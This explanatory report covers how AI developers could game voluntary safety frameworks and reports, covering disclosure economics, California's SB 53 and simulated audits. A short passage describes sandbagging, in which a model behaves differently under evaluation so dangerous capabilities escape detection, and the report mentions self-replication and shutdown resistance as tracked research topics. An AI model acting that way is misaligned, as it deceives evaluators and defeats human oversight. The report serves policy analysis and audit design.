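# How AI developers could game voluntary safety reporting, and how audits could detect it

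## What safety frameworks require and what they leave to the developer

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test it for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it will assess these severe risks and what it must do in response to the results. A *safety report* is any document in which the developer then publishes an assessment of its models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, found that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

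The developer writes the framework, picks most of the tests, interprets the results and words the report. It has discretion at nearly every step, and can use it to make a model look safer than the full evidence would. This is called *gaming*, and it often involves no false statements.

### A threshold, a test and a consequence

The commitment on biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a typical structure. It starts from a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that triggers some response. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give novices, defined as people with a basic technical background in the subject, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests for this with capability evaluations during development and before release. If a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI commits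 not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Critical threshold, which is above High, has a harsher consequence. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also writes that standard, so it sets its own conditions for resuming development.

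This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI has since begun rewriting the document, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but was still using it to classify models at the start of September 2026.

A developer writes its framework in advance and for all its models, whereas a safety report comes later and describes what the developer found. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of safety report that Anthropic publishes. A system card accompanies the release of one model, while a Risk Report comes out every three to six months and covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models and some it uses only internally. OpenAI staff prepare a capabilities report and a safeguards report for internal review, and the public system card condenses them. Samadi worries that, because of this condensing,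 readers of the system card may learn the outcome without being able to follow the evidence that led to it.

### The choices between a test and a published result

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether a commitment like OpenAI's biological one applies to the model. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI because its wording is public and fairly specific. This doesn't imply that OpenAI has more discretion than its competitors.

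The developer has already chosen which risks to look for. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualify. Nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, are instead on a list of research topics that have no High or Critical thresholds. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense for a testing programme, but it keeps dangers that nobody can yet measure well off the list where a bad result would have fixed consequences.

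Another choice is *which version of the model* to test. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release and update it afterwards, so a score for an early version may not hold for the one customers use. Someone also has to decide when an update is large enough to need a new assessment.

Developers also largely decide *which tests* to run. OpenAI's team develops or adopts its own evaluations for each threshold. It wants scalable tests that can keep pace with frequent releases, and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still work. It also prioritizes biological evaluations and treats them as indicators for both biological and chemical weapons, because it thinks the biological threat could be worse. This may well be a sensible use of scarce testers, but it could also let through a model that is strong in chemistry and mediocre in biology.

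*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, through better prompts, access to tools, repeated attempts, and extra training on the task. A half-hearted effort produces a low score, which makes the model look safe. Readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or poor testing unless they know how hard the testers tried.

The score is meaningful only relative to a baseline. OpenAI's threshold defines "counterfactual" assistance as help beyond what a person could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The same model would probably seem to add much less if it were compared with the tools of 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI also reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that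 the overall level of risk does not rise.

Somebody then has to *interpret the threshold*. "Meaningful" assistance has no number attached to it. Nor does "reasonably hardened", OpenAI's description of the targets a model must be able to attack to count as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI first announced that Astra, its 2026 model, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it said that after more evidence and further evaluations it believed the model met that level. OpenAI moved toward caution and published the change, but the threshold's wording did not specify how much evidence was needed to make it. Anthropic also concedes, in Samadi's account, that ruling out some thresholds with confidence has become harder and can take more subjective assessment than it would like.

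OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

Finally, the developer decides *what to publish and when*. OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope of its testing, the evaluations in its tracked categories, its reasons for deployment and, for models beyond the High threshold, the safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this to protect intellectual property or safety. Even a common questionnaire leaves developers wide discretion over what they report. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines a voluntary scheme, backed by the G7 governments, in which companies answer 39 open questions about how they manage AI risks. The first 24 submissions were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and thirteen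 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed those with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models.

That makes seven choices. If each had only two options that a competent expert could defend, and the options combined freely, the developer could produce 128 different assessments of the same model, of which the public would see one.

### Why leave the means open?

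Legal scholars distinguish between rules and principles. A rule prescribes or prohibits a specific behaviour, such as "do not drive faster than 70 miles per hour on a motorway". A principle sets a goal and leaves the means open, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) applies the distinction to AI. An example of a rule is "Before releasing a frontier AI system, it must be evaluated for dangerous model capabilities", and an example of a principle is "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Policymakers decide in advance what a rule requires, and the regulator checks whether the company complied. Under a principle, the company works out what is required when it acts, and the regulator judges case by case whether the result fits the goal. Most real requirements fall between the two.

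OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is closer to a broad principle than to a specific rule. Safety frameworks are unusual because the company that applies the principle also wrote it.

There is a serious case for this latitude because the science is still developing, and nobody can draft a good rule without knowing what adequate behaviour would be. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still at an early stage, and that developers are best placed to improve them. If a legislature wrote today's biology test into law, it would probably have to replace the test soon. In the meantime, companies would have little reason to invent a better one, and some would do no more than the law required.

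Precise rules also create opportunities for gaming. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the carmaker programmed its engines to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it. The cheat was possible because the limits were exact and the test procedure was fixed. Replacing discretion with a prescribed test would therefore change how developers game their reporting, but it's not obvious that they would do it less.

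Confidentiality is another reason for flexibility. A full account of how a model helped a tester to handle a pathogen would also help people who want to cause harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting safety information by recipient. Details of training and development would go only to government. Evidence of dangerous capabilities, safety incidents and safeguards would go to government and also to other developers that contribute information themselves, and to independent experts who can keep it secure. On this view, a duty to publish everything would create a hazard. Another argument for flexibility is that it brings in more organisations. Bogen and colleagues found that the 24 respondents to the G7 questionnaire included 18 large enterprises and three firms with fewer than ten employees, and they doubt that one rigid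 format would have suited all of them.

One argument against principles is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, as Schuett and colleagues themselves assume. They also list drawbacks of principles: compliance is harder to verify, enforcement is more expensive, and some responsibilities can end up with neither the regulator nor the company. A commitment can also be so open-ended that the developer can hardly break it. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found OpenAI's 2025 version more sensibly structured than the previous one. But it objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

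In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) treat the argument that evaluation science is immature as a way of influencing the law. They quote Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who wrote of an earlier California bill in 2024 that the nascency of AI evaluation "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They also cite OpenAI's 2023 suggestion to the US government that it work on maturing "nascent" evaluation practices. They argue that such statements steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Their evidence is mostly public statements and the way companies frame their techniques, so it is better evidence of the argument's effects than of anyone's motives for making it. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people.

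The argument from immature science seems right, but it also weakens the developer's own safety claims. If nobody can reliably measure a dangerous ability, a developer's finding that its model lacks that ability deserves little weight. The argument from confidentiality justifies keeping details from the public, but not from an inspector with a security clearance. Schuett and colleagues recommend combining discretion with oversight. They want policymakers to mandate high-level principles first, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, urgently build up regulatory expertise, and move toward rules over time. Their case for principles depends on that oversight, which a purely voluntary framework lacks.

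### Error, judgement, selection and falsehood

A safety report can make a model look safer than it is even if nobody gamed it. In a hypothetical case, a developer runs five tests of biological assistance on a new model and publishes the overly favourable conclusion that the model is below the High threshold. The developer may have gamed the report, or the error may have another cause.

- Perhaps a scoring script marked correct answers as wrong and nobody noticed. That is an honest error. Over many reports, errors of this sort should make models look more dangerous about as often as they make them look safer.
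- Perhaps the scores were ambiguous, the staff argued about them, and they decided that the help did not amount to "meaningful" assistance. If they publish all five scores with their reasoning, this is a defensible judgement. An outside expert can disagree with it using the same page.
- Perhaps two tests came out well and three came out badly, and the developer published the two. That is *selective reporting*, and every sentence in the report may be true.
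- Perhaps the developer wrote that it had tested the release version, when it knew that it had tested an earlier one. That is a false statement.

Selective reporting is the plainest form of gaming. An interpretation that looks defensible is also gaming if the developer chose it because of the answer it gave, and a reader with only one report usually can't tell. Selection can also happen without a plan. A team that is short of space drops the tests it considers flawed, and people tend to find flaws more readily in a test whose result they dislike. Outsiders can sometimes establish that a report left out unfavourable results, but to show that someone meant to mislead, they generally need material from inside the company, such as discarded results, messages or testimony.

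This report is about what developers do with their own tests and reports, but a model can also distort results by behaving differently under test. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, which it defines as responding to an evaluation in a way that departs significantly from the model's performance under real conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release. In that case, the developer may be the one misled. Sandbagging is still relevant here because OpenAI's framework lets the developer choose between two responses, either using an elicitation method that overcomes it or setting a conservative upper bound on the model's score.

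### What "voluntary" means in late 2026

The common template for frameworks comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to assess severe risks across a model's life, define thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable, specify what they would do as a model approached or crossed those thresholds, name who is accountable, and publish how they do all this. The commitments let signatories decide what each threshold would mean in practice. They are also voluntary, so a company that ignores them breaks no law.

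The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The term covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, counting their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The act became law on 29 September 2025, and that version was still the latest text on the legislative tracker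 LegiScan (*CA SB53*, 2025) at the end of August 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including thresholds, mitigations, cybersecurity, the use of third parties and the risks of using its models internally. The developer supplies the substance for nearly all of them. The law sets no capability threshold, list of tests or minimum level of elicitation, and it requires a description of how the developer uses outside assessors but not an audit. The developer even determines when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, and explains in the framework how it does so. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the change and a justification. SB 53 does fix the size of the harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to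 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. That is far below the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

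OpenAI (2026) responded with a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its "frontier AI framework", so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not be enforceable under the law.

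The law prohibits all frontier developers, large or small, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about their compliance with their frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception was added late. A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists it among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The enacted law sets the maximum at $1 million per violation, allows only the state's Attorney General to sue for the penalty, and names only large frontier developers in the penalty clause.

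In the example of the five biology tests, the false claim about the model version would violate SB 53 if it was material. The scoring bug and the argued judgement would probably come under the exception if they were both sincere and reasonable. Publishing two good results and omitting three bad ones is the hard case. The Attorney General could argue that the two published results were misleading even though they were true. The developer could reply that it only had to publish a summary of the assessments under its own framework, and that the framework provided for only those two tests. To answer that, the Attorney General would have to know that the other three existed. One way to find out is from an employee, since SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the act and tell the Attorney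 General.

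## Models of a developer that chooses what to report

An Attorney General who reads two good test results can't tell whether the developer withheld three bad ones. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually by modeling a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer. This seller can't lie but can withhold information, which is roughly a developer's position under SB 53. More recent models add an auditor who checks some of the reports.

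### Why readers should treat silence as bad news

Suppose every developer runs the same safety test, everyone knows this, and each developer decides whether to publish its score. A higher score means a safer model. The developer with the best score publishes it. Readers then know that a silent developer doesn't have the best score, so the runner-up would look worse than it is if it stayed silent, and it publishes too. The same reasoning applies to each developer down the list, until only the one with the worst score has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this *unravelling*.

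Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, gives an example of students who may disclose their grade averages, which range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 disclose, the silent ones average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to disclose than to be judged by that average. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 disclose as well. The process stops only at 2.0, because students just below any higher cut-off are always above the average of the silent group.

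Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), derived this result for sellers whose disclosures are truthful and cost nothing. Milgrom's salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He may report any of them, conceal them or be vague about them, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law prohibits false advertising. If the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom mentions a regulated firm that selectively provides data to its regulator as another example.

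A safety report that gives no score and states only that a model "did not reach the High threshold" is vague in this sense. An extremely sceptical reader would assume that the model nearly reached it.

This depends on the buyer being able to detect withholding. In another version of Milgrom's model, the salesman reports whatever most favours his case and withholds the rest.

### When outsiders can't tell whether a test took place

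In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. In his model, which Smith sets out, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no information.

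The same model can describe safety scores that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. A developer has a result with probability *q*, and otherwise has nothing to publish. It wants readers to think its AI model is as safe as possible. Readers know all of this, but not whether a silent developer has a result.

The developer publishes any score above some cut-off *T* and hides any score below it. Silent developers are then a mixture:

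- A share 1 − *q* of all developers have no result. Their models average 0.5.
- A share *q* × *T* have a result and are hiding it. Their models average *T*/2.

Readers should value a silent developer's model at the weighted average of the two groups:

value of silence = [(1 − *q*) × 0.5 + *qT* × *T*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qT*]

A developer whose score is exactly *T* must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, so the value of silence has to equal *T*. Putting *T* on the left and multiplying out gives

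*qT*² + 2(1 − *q*)*T* − (1 − *q*) = 0

If *q* is 0.5, this simplifies to *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, so *T* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If *q* is 0.9, it becomes 9*T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, so *T* is about 0.24.

| Chance that a developer holds a result | It stays silent below | Share of developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
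| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | – |

When *q* is 0.5, a developer with a score of 0.05 can withhold it, and readers will treat its model as if it had scored 0.41. Readers also give 0.41 to the model of a developer that has no result, although such a model would score 0.5 on average, because they can't tell that developer apart from those hiding low scores.

Readers' estimates are right on average, at 0.5 across all developers, but this helps little when a regulator has to decide about one particular model. Scepticism doesn't help much either. Developers would hide scores below 0.5 if readers naively valued every silent developer's model at 0.5, and they would still hide scores below 0.41 if readers were perfectly rational.

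Evidence about which tests took place helps much more. Once readers know that a particular developer holds a result, *q* is 1 for that developer and unravelling starts again, even if readers haven't seen the score. A developer could supply this evidence by registering tests before running them, and might also be able to supply it through cryptographic proof that a test ran.

Dye's model treats having a result as a matter of luck, but an AI developer can decide not to test. If readers gave an untested AI model the benefit of the doubt, a developer that expected a bad score would do better by not testing. So a record of which tests took place probably needs to come with a duty to run certain tests.

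### Other reasons to keep quiet

Smith presents a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which disclosure costs the firm a fixed amount *c*. The firm then publishes only if its score exceeds the value of silence by at least *c*. If scores are uniform and everyone knows that the firm has a result, the publication threshold *T* satisfies *T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, the firm withholds every score below 0.2.

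An AI developer might withhold a result because publishing it would reveal a trade secret or a detail that would help someone build a weapon. Smith thinks that harm from disclosure is the more likely reason for silence when managers clearly have the information, as when firms redact contracts that they must file with the US securities regulator. Proof that a test took place would not get such a developer to publish the result, but the developer might show it privately to an inspector, because that would do less harm than publishing it.

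A firm may also be unsure what its audience wants to hear, which is the subject of the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018). For example, a high score on virology questions could attract laboratories as customers but alarm a regulator.

Penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if they later learn that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages are larger or when he is more likely to get caught. One possible reason is that buyers pay more for an asset that comes with a possible claim for damages, which makes silence more attractive to the seller. If so, who receives a penalty can matter as much as its size, and the result may not carry over to SB 53, whose penalties don't go to the developer's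 customers.

### A simulation of repeated audits

The disclosure models assume that whatever a firm publishes is accurate. But a developer can also bias a number by choosing how to measure it, and an auditor may check only some of its reports. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this situation. Burnat and Davidson had the EU's AI Act and its rules for large online platforms in mind, so the simulated auditee is a firm that reports regularly on a running system, rather than a developer testing a new model before release. Most of the tactics have obvious counterparts in pre-release testing.

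A run has 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports. The auditor first commits to a policy for deciding when to audit. The auditee learns the policy and commits to a reporting strategy. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The true value of some measure between 0 and 1, where higher is better, moves up or down by a small random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02.
2. The auditee reports a value and the number of cases behind it, which is either 1,000 or 100.
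3. If the policy calls for an audit, the auditor learns the true value and compares it with the report.

The auditor flags the report if

|reported value − true value| > 1.96 × √[reported value × (1 − reported value) / number of cases]

The right-hand side is the usual 95% margin of error for a percentage. Allowing this much error makes sense because an honest firm that measures a sample will rarely get exactly the true value.

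Burnat and Davidson gave the auditee five ways of gaming its reports:

- *Delay*: report the value from two rounds ago. An AI developer could do something similar by publishing scores from an earlier version of a model.
- *Fixed bias*: add 0.05 to the true value every time, as a firm might by settling on one flattering definition of an ambiguous measure.
- *Best of five*: make five noisy estimates of the true value and report the highest.
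- *Small sample*: when the true value is below 0.40, cut the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and add 0.05.
- *Schedule-aware bias*: report honestly in the rounds that the auditor will check and add 0.05 in the others.

They also gave the auditor five policies:

- *One-shot*: audit once, in round 5.
- *Periodic*: audit every third round, which makes four audits.
- *Random*: audit four rounds picked at random. In the main experiment, the auditee knows which ones.
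- *Minimum sample*: audit every third round, and also flag any report with fewer than 500 cases.
- *Escalation*: audit rounds 4 and 8, but after finding a gap larger than 0.04, audit every round from then on.

The table gives the average round in which the auditor first flagged a report, over 30 runs of each combination. Rounds are numbered from 0, so 2.0 means the third report. A run without any flag counts as 12, which raises some of the averages.

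| Policy | Delay | Fixed bias | Best of five | Small sample | Schedule-aware bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 10.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 | never | never |
| Periodic | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | never | never |
| Random, schedule known | 7.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | never | never |
| Minimum sample | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | never |
| Escalation | 8.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 | never | never |

The small-sample runs start from a true value of 0.30, so that the strategy is active, and the others start from 0.5.

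Delayed reporting is hard to detect in this model partly because it helps the developer so little. The true value is as likely to rise as to fall, so old figures are on average no better than new ones. If the system were steadily getting worse, old figures would always make it look better than it is.

A flag also has no consequences in the simulation, so someone would still have to make the firm correct its reports. Under periodic audits, the auditor flags the fixed bias in round 2, but the auditee keeps adding 0.05 in the eight unaudited rounds. With 1,000 cases in each round, that is 0.05 × 1,000 × 8 = 400 units of misreporting by Burnat and Davidson's measure.

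### The gain from picking the best of five

Best of five is a simple model of selective reporting. Each of the five estimates is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 0.04. The auditee invents nothing, and an expert could defend any of the estimates alone. But each one has an even chance of being too high, so all five fall below the true value only once in 32 tries. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

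1.163 × 0.04 ≈ 0.047

In the simulation with periodic audits, the average gain was 0.045 (standard error 0.003). A firm can therefore gain nearly as much by picking among honest estimates as by adding 0.05 to every report.

The first few estimates bring most of the benefit. By the same calculation, the gain is 0.023 with two estimates, 0.062 with ten and 0.075 with twenty.

These figures assume that the errors in the estimates are independent, which overstates how much the auditee can gain by choosing which one to report. Different versions of a safety test often share questions, graders and prompts, so their errors tend to be in the same direction and the estimates differ less from each other. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the gain from five estimates would be half as large, about 0.023.

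The source of the spread also matters. For a sample of 1,000 cases and a true value of 0.5, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a spread of 0.04 must come mostly from something else, such as different definitions of the measure. If the developer instead kept the definition fixed, drew five fresh sets of 1,000 questions and published the best result, it would gain only about 0.018, and each audit would have roughly a one in eight chance of catching it. With a spread of 0.04, each audit would have about a seven in ten chance.

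A reader who knew that the developer had made five estimates with this spread could subtract 0.047. So, as in Dye's model, knowing how many results exist is useful even if the developer publishes only one of them.

### The protection that a small sample gives

Suppose an auditee's true value is 0.50 and it reports 0.55. If the report covers 1,000 cases, the auditor's margin is about 0.031, well below the gap of 0.05, so the auditor can reject the number. But with only 100 cases the margin is about 0.098, and the auditor has to accept the same false number. The margin equals the gap at roughly 384 cases.

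Weak evidence therefore protects the auditee. Even though the auditor in this simulation knows the true value exactly, it can't call the report wrong, because under the rule, a gap of 0.05 in a sample of 100 could plausibly be due to chance.

Burnat and Davidson turn this into a small theorem, or lemma, about auditors who choose their rounds purely by the calendar and rely only on the margin-of-error rule. For any bias that is larger than the margin at 1,000 cases but no larger than the margin at 100, the auditee has a way to escape:

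- If the auditor skips any round, the auditee can add the bias in that round and report honestly in the rest.
- If the auditor checks every round, the auditee can report on 100 cases each time and add the bias throughout.

More frequent audits stop a developer from exploiting gaps in coverage, but they don't help detect a bias too small for the evidence to reveal. A bias below 0.031 goes undetected however often audits happen, while an auditor who checks the right round will catch one above 0.098 whatever the sample. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the formula. The lemma is mainly useful for showing that an auditor needs both enough coverage and enough evidence.

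When Burnat and Davidson made the auditor more lenient by allowing a tolerance of 0.05 beyond the margin of error, both the fixed bias and the small-sample strategy went undetected under every calendar-based policy. A vague capability threshold might give a developer similar leeway.

### What each remedy fixes

*A minimum sample size* defeats the small-sample strategy at the first audit. But it flags any report with too few cases, whatever the reported value, so it also flags honest firms that have only a small number of cases. In the simulation, a minimum of 500 flags every report based on 100 cases, honest or not. This would be a problem for AI safety testing, because a developer can write 500 multiple-choice questions but would struggle to recruit 500 novices for a laboratory trial. A minimum sample size also does nothing to catch an auditee that knows the audit schedule and behaves well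 only when it is audited.

*Escalation* is effective against a steady bias. The auditor finds the gap in round 4 and then checks every later report, which reduces the misreporting in unchecked rounds to 200, from 400 with periodic audits. Against the small-sample strategy, the auditor notices the gap of 0.05 and checks more often, for eight rounds in all. None of those checks produces a flag, because the gap is within the margin for 100 cases. An auditee that knows about the checks in rounds 4 and 8 reports honestly in both, so the escalation never starts. This is worse than periodic audits, since the auditor checks only two rounds instead of four.

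*A private schedule* prevents the schedule-aware strategy, because the auditee doesn't know which rounds will be audited. Burnat and Davidson kept the four random audit rounds secret and tested two other strategies in its place. When the auditee added 0.05 in every round, the auditor first flagged it in round 1.3 on average. When it guessed the four audit rounds and was honest only in those, the auditor first flagged it in round 2.1 on average. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs. This isn't surprising for the guessing strategy, since it escapes detection only if all four guesses are correct, a 1 in 495 chance.

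Secret audits work less well if the auditee games its reports only occasionally. With four secret audits in 12 rounds, a firm that cheats once has a two in three chance of getting away with it, and one that cheats twice has a 42% chance. A developer might care about only one or two reports, such as those for its flagship models. An auditor would probably do better to check every one of those reports than to rely on surprise. Secrecy also doesn't solve the problem of small samples, because they protect the auditee even in the rounds that the auditor checks. Burnat and Davidson didn't test a secret schedule together with a minimum sample, but the lemma suggests that an auditor would want both.

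More audits also mean more false alarms. When Burnat and Davidson simulated an honest auditee with ordinary sampling noise, the auditor wrongly flagged about 5% of the reports it checked. Over four periodic audits, 16.5% of honest auditees received at least one false flag. A standard correction for multiple comparisons reduced this to 4%, but it delayed the first flag against an auditee using the best-of-five strategy from round 2.7 to round 4.2.

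The real trade-offs are likely to be worse, because the auditor in this model sees the exact truth whenever it looks and has no incentive to be lenient with the firm. The history of auditing in other industries gives grounds to doubt that real auditors would lack such an incentive.

### Scoring the worst version instead of the chosen one

In the simulation, the auditor tries to catch a bad report. Another approach is to design the measure so that the firm's choices can't improve it. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines this approach for platforms that recommend content to children. An auditor runs a detector that gives each item a harm score from 0 to 1, and the platform passes if the average score of the items it recommends is low enough.

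The same harmful post can appear in several versions, with different captions, thumbnails or wording, and the detector may rate them differently. In one of Burnat and Davidson's examples, a harmful item scores 0.95 originally and 0.15 after rewording. If the pass mark is 0.20, a platform can pass while recommending only the reworded version. Burnat and Davidson prove that whenever two equivalent versions get different scores, a platform can change its average score without materially changing what children see.

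They propose grouping equivalent versions in advance and giving every version the highest harm score in its group. The reworded item then also scores 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by switching to it. They show that this is the smallest correction that treats equivalent versions alike and never lowers any version's score.

It also gives the auditor a guarantee. Let α be the lowest group score among the harmful groups. If the groups are correct, then

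harmful share of recommendations ≤ average corrected score / α

In the example, α is 0.85, so a platform that passes at 0.20 can have a harmful share of at most 0.235. The guarantee holds regardless of the platform's goals or how it chooses its recommendations, but it becomes useless if the detector misses one kind of harm entirely. With α at 0.05, the upper limit is 4, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1.

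Burnat and Davidson then simulated 500 random catalogues of content, with a platform that maximises its own benefit subject to passing the audit. When the auditor scored each version directly, the harmful share of the platform's recommendations was 1.00 every time. The share averaged 0.116 under worst-version scoring, and 0.266 when the auditor used each group's average score instead of its highest. Worst-version scoring reduced the platform's benefit from 0.887 to 0.684, so a real platform would have a reason to resist that method. The catalogues were synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson built them so that the detector recognised at least one version of every harmful item.

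Something similar could work for dangerous capabilities. An auditor could list several equivalent prompts or tool set-ups in advance and count only the most dangerous result, so a developer could no longer improve its result by publishing the mildest version. But picking the worst of five noisy estimates has the same statistical problem as picking the best. With a spread of 0.04, it would make the model look 0.047 more dangerous than it is, so the auditor would need larger samples or a correction. The developer would also want the list to be as short and mild as possible, and Burnat and Davidson leave bargaining over the test rules out of their main model.

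Deciding which versions are equivalent is another weak point. If reviewers agree about most items in a group but mislabel a few, the platform can concentrate on those few. Burnat and Davidson therefore argue that the auditor needs a bound on the error for each version, not just a good average rate of agreement.

### Making safe what the auditor can see

A developer can respond to an audit by working on the problems the auditor is most likely to notice, without misreporting anything. Burnat and Davidson, in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), study audits that use differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any individual in the data. The auditor has a fixed privacy budget, so allocating more of it to one statistic makes that statistic more accurate and the others noisier. The auditor announces how it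 will divide this budget and its limited capacity to follow up on findings, and the developer then decides where to direct its safety effort.

In one worked example, three harms are equal in size, but the public cares three times as much about one of them. If the auditor divides its attention equally, the developer divides its effort equally too, and 84% of each harm remains. If the auditor instead gives the important harm 60% of its follow-up and 80% of its privacy budget, the developer moves most of its effort to that harm. The important harm then falls to 69% of its original size, while the other two rise to 95%. Total harm drops by about 5% when weighted by public concern but rises slightly when unweighted, so whether the change is an improvement depends on whether the weights are right.

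An auditor's uneven attention can also make outcomes worse. Burnat and Davidson prove this for two harms that are identical except that the auditor sees one less well. They measure outcomes with an "observability gap", which gives remaining harm more weight where the public cares more and the auditor sees less. If the developer spends its whole safety budget and the less visible harm has at least as much weight in this measure, the developer's response to the audit makes the gap larger than dividing effort equally would. Otherwise, the response can make the gap larger or smaller.

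The auditor doesn't always do best by looking hardest where the harm is greatest, either. In their counterexample, two harms are equally large and equally important, but privacy noise hides one of them more. The auditor does better by giving more of the privacy budget to the harder-to-see harm than by dividing it equally.

Burnat and Davidson also wrote an algorithm that accounts for how the developer will respond. In synthetic tests, it reduced the observability gap by 5–14% compared with equal attention when all harms mattered equally, and by 20–44% when some harms mattered more than others. In the second case, it also did 13–20% better than an auditor who simply followed the public's priorities. At the tightest privacy budget, all the methods did about equally well.

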